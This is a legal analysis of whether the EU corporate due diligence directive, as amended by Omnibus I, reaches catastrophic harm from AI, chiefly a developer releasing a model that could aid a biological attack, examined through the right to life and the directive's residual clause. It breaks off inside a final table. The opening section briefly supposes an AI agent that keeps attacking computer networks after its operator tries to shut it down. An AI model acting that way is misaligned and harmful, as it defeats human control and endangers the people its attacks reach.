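# Does the EU's corporate due diligence directive cover catastrophic harm from AI?

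## What does the directive require, and which harms does it count?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their own business, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains, and to act on what they find. It was written with global production in mind. The preamble in the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), places the harms "in particular at the level of raw material sourcing and manufacturing". Neither the articles nor the annex mentions artificial intelligence, but the duties are general and apply to any AI developer that is large enough.

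Suppose such a developer tests a new model before release and learns that it could help someone make a biological weapon. However many people might die, the directive requires the developer to take steps to prevent the harm only if it counts as an "adverse impact", the directive's term for the harms that trigger its duties. If it does count, a public authority can fine the developer for failing to take those steps.

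The biological weapon is a case of mass-casualty misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to kill or injure very many people, whether with a pathogen or through an attack on infrastructure such as a power grid. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator, in ways they cannot promptly stop or correct, and nobody need intend any harm. A modest example would be an AI agent that keeps attacking computer networks after its operator has tried to shut it down. In the catastrophic version, the same behavior happens at a scale that kills many people. The two look quite different to a lawyer because misuse puts another person's crime between the company and the victims, while a loss of control may involve only the company's own system.

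### Who must comply, and from when

A company formed under the law of an EU member state is in scope if it has more than 5,000 employees on average and a net worldwide turnover above EUR 1.5 billion. A company from outside the EU is in scope if its turnover within the EU exceeds EUR 1.5 billion, regardless of how many employees it has. A parent company that does not meet the conditions itself is still in scope if its group does. In every case the conditions have to be met in two consecutive financial years. A separate test based on royalties applies to franchising and licensing businesses. It is unlikely to cover an AI developer because it requires licensees to share a common identity and use uniform business methods.

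The directive has no headcount test for foreign companies, which could matter a good deal for AI, where a firm can earn a lot with few staff. An American laboratory with 2,000 employees and EUR 2 billion of sales in the EU would be in scope, while a French one with the same staff and sales would not, unless it belonged to a larger group. According to the European Union's 2024 preamble, lawmakers left out the test because EU law's notion of an employee does not transfer easily to other countries, and because turnover in the EU is a fair proxy for a company's effect on the EU market.

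SOMO's *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*, a count by a Dutch research organisation that campaigns on corporate accountability, found that the directive covers 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups. Of those groups, 974 have their headquarters in the EU and 182 in the United States. The figures for foreign groups are partly estimates, because most companies do not report their EU revenue separately. SOMO's published breakdown does not list AI developers as a separate category.

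The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Omnibus I, made the thresholds much higher in February 2026 and loosened several of the duties. The European Parliament's official summary, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026), gives the purpose as simplification to boost the EU's competitiveness. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing, *Omnibus I* (2026), compares the old and new rules and puts the drop in the number of companies covered at about 70%, close to SOMO's 71% for groups based in the EU. The main changes are these.

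| | Before Omnibus I | Since Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | over 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million worldwide turnover | over 5,000 employees and EUR 1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies | over EUR 450 million EU turnover | over EUR 1.5 billion EU turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2027 | 26 July 2028 |
| Ceiling on fines | at least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
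| Civil liability | EU-wide regime | national law |
| Last resort against a harmful business partner | end the relationship | suspend the relationship |
| Climate transition plan | compulsory | no longer compulsory |
| Definition of adverse impact | as adopted in 2024 | unchanged |
| Annex | as adopted in 2024 | unchanged |

Omnibus I therefore reduced the number of companies that must look for harm but did not change the list of harms they must look for. The only definitions it reworded were "stakeholders" and "risk factors". Its preamble does have a different emphasis. In 2024 the lawmakers wrote that the directive "aims to comprehensively cover human rights", but in recital 36 of the amending directive they wrote that it does not aim to provide a comprehensive framework for protecting human rights in companies' operations. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns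 the range of rights that due diligence covers, while the later one concerns other bodies of law, such as product safety, that due diligence does not replace. Still, a company that wants a narrow reading of the annex will probably cite the later statement.

An EU directive requires member states to pass national laws that carry it out, and companies owe their duties under those laws. Member states must pass the laws for this directive by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. The duty to publish an annual statement starts with financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2030. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has until 26 July 2027 to issue its general guidelines on how to carry out due diligence. No court has yet ruled on what the annex covers.

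### What a company in scope has to do

The directive's core duties are to identify adverse impacts, prioritize them, prevent or end them, and remedy those that have occurred. The duties cover potential impacts as well as actual ones, so they can apply to a developer before anyone has attempted an attack.

A company identifies adverse impacts in two stages. It first scopes its operations in general terms, using only reasonably available information, and then assesses in depth the areas where adverse impacts are most likely and most severe. The results of a developer's own safety tests would surely count as reasonably available. People who might suffer from an adverse impact can also complain to the company, and if the complaint is well-founded, the impact counts as identified under the directive, whatever the company's own assessment concluded. If the company cannot address all the impacts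 at once, it ranks them by severity and likelihood.

Article 10, on prevention, applies to potential impacts that the company has identified or should have identified, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by declining to test. The measures it lists include an action plan with timelines and indicators, investment in facilities or processes, and changes to the company's strategy and operations, "including purchasing practices, design and distribution practices". For the developer in the example, such changes could mean training the model to refuse dangerous requests, restricting who may use it, or holding back the release, though the text names no measure specific to software. The directive requires "appropriate measures", meaning those that can address the harm effectively, in proportion to its severity and likelihood, and that are reasonably available to the company.

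Recital 19 of the European Union's 2024 text describes the directive's main duties as "obligations of means", so companies do not have to guarantee that adverse impacts will never occur. A developer that took appropriate measures would have complied even if its model was still misused. If a company causes an adverse impact, alone or jointly with others, it must restore the people or the environment harmed as nearly as possible to their earlier situation, in proportion to its part in the harm. For mass deaths, this remediation can only mean compensation and repayment of what public authorities spend.

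National supervisory authorities enforce the duties. They can investigate on their own initiative or after any person raises a concern, order a company to stop an infringement, and adopt interim measures where there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. The power to adopt interim measures is probably the best suited to a dangerous model that is about to be released, but it enforces the directive's duties and so depends on the same definition of harm. Member states must set the ceiling on fines at 3% of a company's net worldwide turnover, or of the group's consolidated turnover if the company is the parent of a group. For an EU company at the turnover threshold, the maximum fine is about EUR 45 million.

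Omnibus I deleted the EU-wide rule that made companies liable for damages, so each member state now decides whether victims can claim damages for a breach of due diligence. Where national law holds a company liable, victims have a right to full compensation but not to punitive damages.

The EU also has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act. In *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law expects companies to argue that complying with the AI Act satisfies their duties under the directive, because Article 1(3) of the directive gives precedence to more specific EU laws. The institute's example is a hiring system that harms workers' rights. It does not discuss the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which are closer to the biological case. Article 1(3) is too narrow to support the companies'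 argument. It applies only where the other law pursues the same objectives and conflicts with the directive, and then only to the extent of the conflict, so a developer that can obey both laws must do so.

### Which harms count

Article 3(1)(b) to (d) defines an adverse impact as either an adverse human rights impact or an adverse environmental impact. It contains no general category for serious harm or danger to the public. Scale alone cannot bring a harm within the definition, because the directive defines a "severe adverse impact" as an especially significant adverse impact, so the harm must already fall into one of the two categories.

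The directive's coverage of human rights starts from Part I, Section 1 of the annex, which lists sixteen entries, beginning with the right to life and the prohibition of torture. Eight of the entries concern work, including forced labour and child labour. An adverse human rights impact is an impact on persons that results from an abuse of one of these rights, as enshrined in certain treaties. The directive does not define "abuse", and recital 32 of the 2024 preamble refers to international human rights law for its meaning. Some entries are worded more tightly than others. The entry on the right to life explicitly covers more than the example it gives, which is a death caused by security guards whom a company failed to instruct or control.

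Section 2 of Part I lists the treaties: the two United Nations covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights; the Convention on the Rights of the Child; and eight fundamental conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Section 1 omits some rights that these treaties protect, such as freedom of expression, which is in the covenant on civil and political rights. Under Article 3(1)(c)(ii), the residual clause, abuse of such a right can still be an adverse impact if a company is capable of abusing the right, the abuse directly impairs an interest the treaties protect, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

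Part II of the annex lists sixteen prohibitions and obligations from environmental treaties. Many are quite technical, covering subjects such as mercury in products, persistent organic pollutants, exports of hazardous waste and discharges from ships. An adverse environmental impact is one that results from a breach of these, or of the last two entries in Part I, Section 1, which concern environmental degradation and the taking of land and resources. The directive has no residual clause for the environment, so damage that breaches none of the listed entries is not an adverse environmental impact, even if the company foresaw it.

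So the definition is more open for some kinds of harm than for others. An abuse of a listed right that affects people always counts. An abuse of an unlisted right counts if the right is in one of the named treaties and the conditions hold. Rights found only in other treaties, and environmental harms outside the list, would count only if the annex were changed. The annex contains no treaty on weapons or AI, so the developer's biological risk can qualify only under a provision drafted with something else in mind.

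### Whose conduct counts

A company must examine its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain covers business partners involved in the design, sourcing, manufacture and supply of what goes into a product, and in the development of the product or service. For an AI developer, this plausibly includes chip suppliers and firms that label training data. Downstream, the chain covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. Recital 26 of the European Union's 2024 text excludes downstream partners for services, and the definition also excludes the distribution of products under export control once a state has authorised the export. A customer who puts questions to a model does not distribute, transport or store it for the developer, so the customer's use is not itself in the chain. A firm that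 distributes copies of a model on the developer's behalf might be in the chain if the model is a product, but the directive defines neither "product" nor "service".

That leaves the developer's own operations. Article 8 covers adverse impacts "arising from" them, and they ordinarily include training, testing and releasing a model. The developer therefore cannot dismiss the biological risk just because the person who would build the weapon is outside its chain of activities. However, Article 10 requires a company choosing preventive measures to consider whether the impact may be caused by the company alone, by the company together with a subsidiary or business partner, or by a business partner alone. The list does not mention a stranger who uses the product to build a weapon, which could mean the drafters intended to exclude such harm. The better reading is probably that a developer that releases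 a model it knows to be dangerous is itself one of the causes. That reading needs support from the human rights law that gives "abuse" its meaning, above all the law on the right to life.

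## Does the right to life cover mass deaths from misuse of AI?

The right to life is the first entry in the directive's annex and the most obvious one to apply to mass deaths. An attacker who uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen plainly deprives the victims of life. But the developer has duties under the directive only if the deaths result from an "abuse" of the right to life that arises from its own operations, because the attacker is outside its chain of activities. The main legal difficulty is deciding whether a company that supplied the model has itself abused that right.

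### The wording of the entry

Point 1 of the annex to the directive's current text bases the meaning of the right to life on Article 6(1) of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Article 6(1) recognizes every human being's right to life, requires the law to protect that right, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. Point 1 does not refer to the other paragraphs of Article 6, which concern the death penalty and genocide.

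Point 1 is not limited to a particular group, unlike several other entries in the annex, such as point 7, which concerns workers' access to housing, food and water. The victims need not work for the company, live near its sites or live in the EU, so the wording of point 1 covers strangers who die in an epidemic on another continent as much as employees who die in a factory.

A company can abuse the right to life without intending a death or carrying it out. In the entry's one example, security guards cause a death because the company failed to instruct or control them. The guards may even be police officers or soldiers, since the entry mentions public as well as private guards. Abuse of the right is "not restricted to" this example.

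A developer's lawyer would answer that the guards are working for the company when they kill, whereas a terrorist who misuses a model is breaking the developer's rules. A company can instruct its guards but has much weaker means of controlling a stranger. The words "not restricted to" make it hard to treat the guards' relationship with the company as a requirement, but a court could still take the example as a sign of how close a connection the drafters expected between the company and the killer.

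Because the annex lists the right to life, the residual clause's condition that the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk does not apply to it. Nele Meyer and Christopher Patz conclude in *Dividing the Indivisible* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that every company in scope has due diligence obligations for the listed rights, while obligations for other rights depend on the context in which the company operates. In the biological case this makes only a modest practical difference, because foreseeability still matters. Article 10 requires a company to prevent only impacts that it identified or should have identified, and foreseeable harm is also part of what the right to life means in international law.

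### What Article 6 protects against

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the ICCPR, gave the fullest account of that meaning in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. General comments do not have the force of a treaty or a judgment. But point 1 ties the right to life to Article 6(1), and Meyer and Patz argue that companies, authorities and judges will therefore have to take the recommendations of such treaty bodies into account.

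The committee rejects a narrow interpretation of the right to life. Paragraph 3 describes it as an entitlement to be free from acts and omissions that are intended to cause death or "may be expected to cause" it. Paragraph 6 defines a deprivation of life as life-ending harm that is intentional or "otherwise foreseeable and preventable" and results from an act or omission. Neither paragraph requires the person responsible to kill the victim directly. In the biological case, the act would be releasing the model. The developer's test results make the deaths foreseeable, at least as a possibility, and the developer could prevent them, or make them less likely, by restricting or withholding the model.

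The two paragraphs may, however, set different standards. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of leading to an attack, the attack is foreseeable in a loose sense, but few people would say that releasing the model "may be expected to cause" deaths. The UN Human Rights Committee does not give a probability, and a developer would rely on the stricter wording.

Under paragraph 7, states' obligations extend to reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life, and a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The directive similarly covers potential adverse impacts.

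Much of the general comment concerns killings by people who do not act for the state. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and companies. States must take adequate measures to prevent foreseen killings by criminals and terrorist groups, reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorised people, and keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. They must also ensure that companies based in their territory act consistently with Article 6 when the companies' activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. The committee also wants states to draw up contingency plans for disasters, including massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would fall within the scope of Article 6. A government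 that knew of the developer's test results and did nothing would run a real risk of violating that article.

These duties require states to take only reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them. Article 6 also prohibits only arbitrary deprivations of life, and the committee considers reasonableness, necessity and proportionality when judging what is arbitrary. A developer could therefore argue that releasing a valuable model with sensible safeguards is reasonable, even though some risk of misuse remains. An attack that injures people without killing anyone fits point 1 less well, because a deprivation of life goes beyond bodily injury. Such an attack might instead come under point 3 of the annex, on liberty and security, which the committee regards as overlapping with the right to life.

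### The pesticide case

The UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay* (2019) shows how these principles apply when a business creates the danger. According to *Human Rights and the Environment*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, it was the committee's first decision on states' duty to protect people from environmental degradation under Article 6 and the ICCPR's protection of family life.

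The complainants were small farmers in Colonia Yerutí, a settlement of at most about 400 people. Industrial soybean farms had grown up around it since 2005, and the growers sprayed pesticides next to the residents' homes, although Paraguayan law required a buffer zone of 100 metres. The residents said they complained to the authorities every year and never received a reply. In January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, who was 26, fell ill with vomiting and fever and died on the way to a hospital more than four hours away. Within days another 22 residents were in hospital with similar symptoms. Technicians found banned pesticides in the family's well. A few months later a Paraguayan court ruled that the state had failed in its duty to protect the residents' health and ordered two agencies to do their jobs, but the residents said nobody carried out the order and the spraying continued.

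The UN Human Rights Committee found that Paraguay had violated Article 6. It regarded spraying on this scale as "a reasonably foreseeable threat" to the residents' lives. Government authorities had known about it for at least five years and taken no action.

Parts of the decision support the argument that the directive covers AI misuse. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation in the case of the residents who survived as well as the man who died, and it did not require proof that pesticides had killed him. The authorities never carried out an autopsy, despite four requests, and the committee held the missing evidence against the state because states often have sole access to such information. An AI developer also holds its own test results, although the directive does not require a supervisory authority to hold missing results against the developer. Paraguay had also objected that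 the ICCPR contains no environmental rights. The committee allowed the complaint because the residents relied on their right to life. By the same reasoning, a lethal risk does not fall outside point 1 just because the annex has no entry for AI or biological weapons.

The case does not help with the hardest point, which is how to treat killings by someone who misuses a company's product. The growers exposed the residents to poison directly, in the ordinary course of their business and in breach of the law. The committee did not discuss the pesticide's manufacturer, which would be a closer parallel to the AI developer. The danger was also continuous and affected a few hundred identifiable people, whereas nobody can name the victims of a future biological attack, which may never happen. Most importantly, the committee was judging Paraguay and had no power to rule on whether the growers had abused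 anyone's rights.

### From a state's duty to a company's

A state must respect the right to life by not taking life arbitrarily, and must also protect people from being killed by others. Companies have only the first kind of responsibility. The European Union's *Directive on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024) draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011. Its preamble summarises them as saying that businesses should avoid infringing human rights and address the adverse impacts in which they are involved. Meyer and Patz, in the Verfassungsblog article, agree that nobody expects businesses to take over states' obligations to protect and fulfil human rights.

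So a supervisory authority cannot simply replace "state" with "company" in General Comment 36. The passages on criminals, terrorists and lethal weapons concern the state's duty to protect. A developer has no general duty to fight bioterrorism, and if a group makes a weapon without using its model, the developer has not abused anyone's right to life, even if it could have done a lot to stop them.

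The passages that define the right are easier to apply to companies. They describe what every person is entitled to be free from, and a company can cause a foreseeable and preventable death just as a state can. The argument for coverage must therefore be that the developer itself fails to respect the right to life when it gives people access to a model that it knows could help them kill on a large scale. Paragraph 63 of the UN Human Rights Committee's text offers some support, noting that states must not aid or assist non-state actors in violating the right to life. A rule against helping someone to kill concerns one's own behaviour, so it is easier to apply to a company than a duty to police other people. But aiding someone usually implies knowing what they intend to do, so the argument is weaker for a developer that knows only that some unidentified user might attempt an attack.

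### When someone else does the killing

Article 8(1) covers the developer's own operations, which include deciding how to design its model, which safeguards to build in and who may use it. Article 10(2)(d) treats these decisions as the company's own business, because the preventive measures it lists include changes to the company's design and distribution practices. If a company may have to redesign a product to prevent an adverse impact, adverse impacts presumably include those that occur when people use the product. Two other provisions support this reading. Companies must consider risk factors at the level of products and services, and the definition of stakeholders includes people whose rights a company's products or services could directly affect.

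The argument is stronger where the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. The developer is providing a service when the misuse happens, and its own system produces the dangerous answer. Under Recital 24 of the European Union's 2024 text, due diligence should cover impacts arising in the provision of services, including at the level of a company's own operations. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download and run, its own operations involving a downloaded copy may have ended with the decision to publish.

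BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, takes a similar view in its advice to technology companies, written before lawmakers adopted Omnibus I. It considers a product's impacts to be in scope where they are connected to the company's own operations. One of its examples is selling surveillance software to buyers who are likely to use it for persecution. As in the biological case, the customer uses the company's product to do harm. But BSR cites no article of the directive to support the example, and its advice has no legal authority.

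A developer could counter that the lawmakers left out the use of products. Recital 24 refers to the production, distribution, transport and storage of a product, but not to its use. The definition of the chain of activities also excludes customers who merely use a product or service. The developer would argue that this limit would be pointless if the directive still covered those customers' conduct through the company's own operations, because every harmful use of a product can be traced to someone's decision to make and sell it.

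The preamble of the European Union's 2024 text also supports this reply. Recital 46 explains that the reference to design and distribution practices is meant to address impacts in the upstream and downstream parts of the chain of activities, such as those that result from deadlines or specifications a company imposes on its business partners. Recital 25 shows that the lawmakers evidently knew customers can misuse products. It mentions the danger that buyers will use exported goods for repression, but explains that the EU's export control rules deal with it.

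This narrows the argument from own operations, but I do not think it defeats it. Even if the developer must answer for its own decision to release a model, the limit on the chain of activities still has a purpose, because it spares the developer from investigating each customer's affairs or answering for uses it had no particular reason to expect. Recital 46 is part of the preamble, so it can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, and Article 10(2)(d) does not limit design changes to problems within the chain. Under recital 25, exporters should also take their due diligence findings into account when they comply with the export rules, which would be slightly odd if due diligence could never reveal a risk of misuse.

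### Causing, contributing and being linked

The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it through a business relationship. According to Meyer and Patz in Verfassungsblog, human rights abuse in international standards covers all three. The directive uses only the word "cause", and recital 45 of the European Union's 2024 text explains how the directive's categories correspond to the international ones.

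| International term | Equivalent in recital 45 | The developer in the biological case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company causes the harm by itself | Doubtful, because the attacker decides to kill |
| Contributing | The company causes the harm jointly with a subsidiary or business partner | The best description of what happened, but the attacker may not be a business partner |
| Being directly linked | Only a business partner in the chain of activities causes the harm | No, because the attacker is outside the chain |

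The relevant category is contribution, but the directive's version of it fits this case awkwardly. A "business partner" is an entity with which the company has a commercial agreement related to its operations, products or services. Read literally, this definition includes a business that pays to use the model. Article 10 covers harm caused by a partner alone only if the partner is in the company's chain of activities, but it does not repeat this condition for harm that the partner and the company cause jointly. So if a corporate customer used the model to develop a pathogen, the developer could be a joint cause even though the customer is outside the chain. A lone attacker with a personal account is harder to include, because "entity" may well exclude private individuals. Someone who stole the model would have no agreement with the developer.

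Recital 45 may close this gap. It says that a company's duty to address the impacts it causes applies even if "third parties outside of the company's chain of activities" are also causing them, so an outsider's crime does not excuse a company that is itself a cause. This does not establish that the company is a cause, but the recital also says that the directive's wording covers the same causal relationships as the international frameworks. If substantial help to a stranger counts as contributing under the Guiding Principles, it should count under the directive too.

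The help would have to be substantial, since recital 45 excludes "minor or trivial contributions". Without a threshold like this, the argument would also cover the makers of cars, kitchen knives and fertiliser, who can all foresee that someone will kill with their products. Hardly anyone would accuse them of abusing the right to life. An AI developer is in a different position if its own tests show that a particular model gives real help in killing large numbers of people and it fails to take effective precautions that are available.

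### How much a model helps an attacker

Whether a model gives that much help is a question of fact, and there is little public evidence on it. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biological tasks in a laboratory. Of those with help from AI models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer could cite this as evidence that its contribution to any attack would be trivial.

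The trial would be weak evidence. If its two groups were about the same size, the percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It tested novices, but other people might also attempt an attack. It also used models from mid-2025, which will be about four years old when the directive's duties begin to apply in July 2029. A supervisory authority would have to consider the model that the developer proposed to release.

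The developers' own assessments are likely to matter more. Developers report on chemical and biological risk in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's capabilities and safety. A developer that has tested for a danger, described it in writing and built safeguards against it will struggle to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable. But the assessment does not prove that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, and may even conclude that it would not. In most disputes, then, the developer will find it easier to contest its contribution than foreseeability.

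In the example of the developer whose tests reveal a biological risk, if the tests show that the model gives an attacker substantial help that is hard to get elsewhere, and the developer releases it without restrictions, an authority would have a good case that the release is a potential abuse of the right to life. I think a court would more likely than not agree, but the arguments about customers' use are strong enough that it could disagree.

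If the developer restricts access and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, the remaining risk can still be an adverse impact, but the developer has probably complied by taking appropriate measures. If the developer protects the model so poorly that someone steals it, this failure looks rather like the lack of control in the security-guard example. If the model adds little to what an attacker could learn from published sources, the developer has not abused the right to life, even if the attacker used the model and killed thousands of people.

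## What does the clause for unlisted rights add?

The right to life covers an AI-assisted attack because it kills or could kill people. An attack can also permanently injure survivors, corrupt an election or wipe out people's savings, and Section 1 of the annex has no specific entry for most of these harms. If Section 1 omits the right at issue, the directive's duties can still apply through the residual clause, Article 3(1)(c)(ii).

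The ICCPR and its sister treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), are the most useful for AI of the treaties the clause can draw on. In the current text, the clause has three conditions: a company can abuse the right, the abuse directly impairs "a legal interest" the treaties protect, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. The wording of these conditions is awkward, and the earlier drafts are one of the few guides to what the lawmakers meant.

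### From the 2022 proposal to the final text

The European Commission's *Annex to the proposal for a Directive* (2022) placed the clause at the end of the list of rights, as point 21. It covered the violation of any right that the other twenty points left out but the listed agreements included. The Commission listed fourteen human rights instruments, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and eight labour conventions. The violation had to directly impair a protected legal interest, and the company had to be able to establish both the risk and the measures it should take. Article 3 of the proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022) reproduces, defined an adverse human rights impact by the violation of a listed right or prohibition and added no further conditions.

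National governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU in December 2022. A note prepared for that meeting, the Council's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), explains that they kept the catch-all to protect the indivisibility of human rights, the idea that rights depend on one another and nobody should pick and choose among them. But they also wanted "maximum predictability for companies", so they limited the annex to obligations that companies can observe and to treaties that every member state had ratified. They therefore removed the Universal Declaration, which is not a treaty.

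Amnesty International's *Recommendations for material scope (human rights)*, written with five other organisations before the final negotiations, reproduces the Council's conditions in full. The clause was to cover only rights that a company, or a legal entity other than a state, could abuse. It also applied only if the company could have identified the abuse in its own operations or those of its subsidiaries or business partners.

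The six organisations wanted all the conditions deleted. They objected that companies could ignore abuses involving state actors, that victims would have more to prove in court, and that companies would have to apply a complicated test to every possible impact. Their example was sexual violence, which is a known risk in mining and garment factories but was not covered comprehensively by any of the competing lists. They also claimed that companies would have to consider unlisted rights only in their own operations, but this seems to conflict with the Council's wording, which also mentions subsidiaries and business partners.

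Amnesty International and its partners preferred the European Parliament's definition, which defined an adverse impact as any action that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a right. Under that definition, a supervisory authority in the biological case would not have had to show that the developer's release of the model was an "abuse", but it would still have had to connect the release with the victims' injuries.

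Parliament and Council negotiators met five times between June and December 2023. They did not adopt Parliament's definition, and a later note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reports that they kept the logic of the annex. However, they softened two of the Council's conditions. In *Synopse zur Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D)*, Rothenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the German firm Gleiss Lutz, compare the agreed draft with the original proposal. Their comparison shows point 21 struck out of the annex and the clause written into Article 3.

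| | Commission, 2022 | Council, 2022 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Annex, point 21 | Article 3 | Article 3 |
| Who must be able to abuse the right | No condition | A company, or a legal entity other than a state | A company or legal entity |
| Effect of the abuse | Directly impairs a protected legal interest | Same | Same |
| What the company could have known | The risk of impairment, and the measures to take | The abuse itself | The risk that the right may be affected |

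### Rights that a company can abuse

FIDH's guide for campaigners, *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2024), argues that every right meets the condition that a company can abuse it. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, relies on the UN Guiding Principles, which recognise that companies can affect any human right. In one of its examples, a community loses access to clean water because a company polluted the supply. The state has the duty to ensure access, but the company contributes to the state's failure.

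The drafting history gives this argument some support. Meyer and Patz, writing in Verfassungsblog, welcome the removal of the words "other than a Member State" from the final text. They take those words to refer to duties that only states have. Without them, the condition is very easy to meet on a literal reading, because a state is also a legal entity.

But a court will hesitate to read a condition in a way that excludes nothing, especially one the negotiators chose to keep. The condition also requires that a company can abuse the right, and a company can affect a right without being able to abuse it. For example, a foreigner has the right not to be expelled without a lawful decision. A company might lobby for the expulsion or supply the aircraft, but only a state can make the decision. If the condition excluded rights of this kind, it would still have some use, and it would not exclude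 any right that a company can infringe alone or jointly with someone else. For AI, the doubtful cases are rights that concern government, such as the right to vote.

### Direct impairment of a legal interest

Meyer and Patz call this condition problematic because the directive does not explain how a legal interest differs from a right, and FIDH makes the same complaint. One possible answer is that the right is the entitlement and the interest is the good it protects, such as a person's health. The condition would then exclude breaches that leave nobody worse off, but it would not exclude any large-scale attack on that ground.

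The word "directly" is the more serious obstacle. Because due diligence extends to subsidiaries and business partners, Meyer and Patz conclude that the condition must also apply to abuses by those entities, so the company itself need not be the immediate cause of the harm. The wording supports their reading, since it requires the abuse to impair the interest directly.

Their argument does not settle the biological case, where the abuse has to be the developer's own decision to release the model. The victims are injured when a criminal later chooses to attack them. The developer would argue that the criminal impaired their health directly and that its own contribution was at most indirect.

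An authority can fairly answer this defence by citing FIDH, which argues that whether an impairment is direct is separate from how closely the company was involved, and recital 45 of the preamble, under which a company can cause harm together with outsiders. Even so, the defence is unavailable for listed rights, because the word "directly" appears only in the residual clause. Misuse by outsiders is therefore harder to bring under an unlisted right than under the right to life, which is listed.

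### A foreseeable risk

The final wording on foreseeability is much more favourable to victims than the Council's. As Meyer and Patz explain, it is easier to foresee a risk than an actual impact, and easier to foresee that a right may be affected than that someone will abuse it. (Their post refers to nineteen listed entries because it follows the numbering of an earlier draft. The adopted annex has sixteen, and the conditions are the same.)

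The difference matters for AI because the worst harms have not happened yet. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can break into hospital computer systems. The developer cannot know who will attack which hospital, so under the Council's draft it could have argued that there was no abuse to identify. Under the adopted text, it is enough that the developer could foresee a risk to patients' health.

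The assessment takes account of the company's business, its sector and the places where it operates. The clause might therefore apply even to a developer that has run no tests, if its competitors have published evidence that similar models help attackers. Meyer and Patz also expect complaints and consultations to increase what companies can foresee, and therefore the range of rights they must consider. If hospitals warned a developer that criminals were using its model against them, the developer would struggle to argue that further attacks were unforeseeable.

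FIDH objects that the condition is circular. Companies carry out due diligence to discover risks, so it makes little sense for the duty to depend on whether they could foresee them. This flaw would be serious if the test were what the company actually knew, but the words "could have reasonably foreseen" set an objective standard. The condition therefore probably excludes only harms that a sensible company in the same business had no reason to expect.

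The more practical problem is uncertainty, which worries Meyer and Patz. A company may not find out whether an unlisted right counts in its case until an authority disagrees with it.

### The German catch-all

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, which has applied since January 2023, also ends its list of human rights risks with a catch-all. Section 2(2) no. 12 covers unlisted conduct that is directly capable of impairing a protected legal position in an especially serious way. The conduct must also be obviously unlawful on a reasonable assessment of all the circumstances. The Commission may have borrowed from this clause, since "protected legal position" is close to the directive's "legal interest".

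The German clause is much harder to meet. An attack that injures thousands of people is especially serious, and the attacker's conduct is obviously unlawful. But the company's own conduct must also be obviously unlawful, and a developer could argue that no law clearly prohibited it from releasing the model. The directive's residual clause requires neither especially serious harm nor obvious illegality. Meyer and Patz draw a similar contrast with another part of the German act, which requires companies to address risks beyond their direct suppliers only if they have "substantiated knowledge" of them. They consider foresight of a risk a much lower threshold.

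The German clause may not last long. The parties that formed Germany's government in 2025 agreed to replace the act with a law implementing the directive. Article 1(2) of the directive, as amended by Omnibus I, expressly allows member states to bring their due diligence laws into line with it. For companies the directive covers, Germany could not copy its old thresholds into the new law, because they would exclude harms that meet the directive's definition.

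### Which AI harms could the clause reach?

The clause covers rights that Section 1 does not list, but Section 1 lists several rights only in part. For example, point 8 protects children's health, and point 15 protects everyone's health only against environmental degradation. An adult's general right to health, under Article 12 of the ICESCR, is best treated as an unlisted right. A developer could argue that the lawmakers considered health and deliberately left the rest out. But the clause exists for rights that the lawmakers left out, and it would never apply if leaving a right out were enough to exclude it.

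The table shows how the three conditions apply to this right and four others, assuming that the developer's conduct would amount to an abuse if the right were listed.

| Unlisted right | AI harm it might cover | Can a company abuse it? | Is the impairment direct? | Is the risk foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health of adults (ICESCR 12) | Injuries from a pathogen or from an attack on hospitals | Yes | Disputed if a criminal intervenes | Yes, if tests or published evidence point to it |
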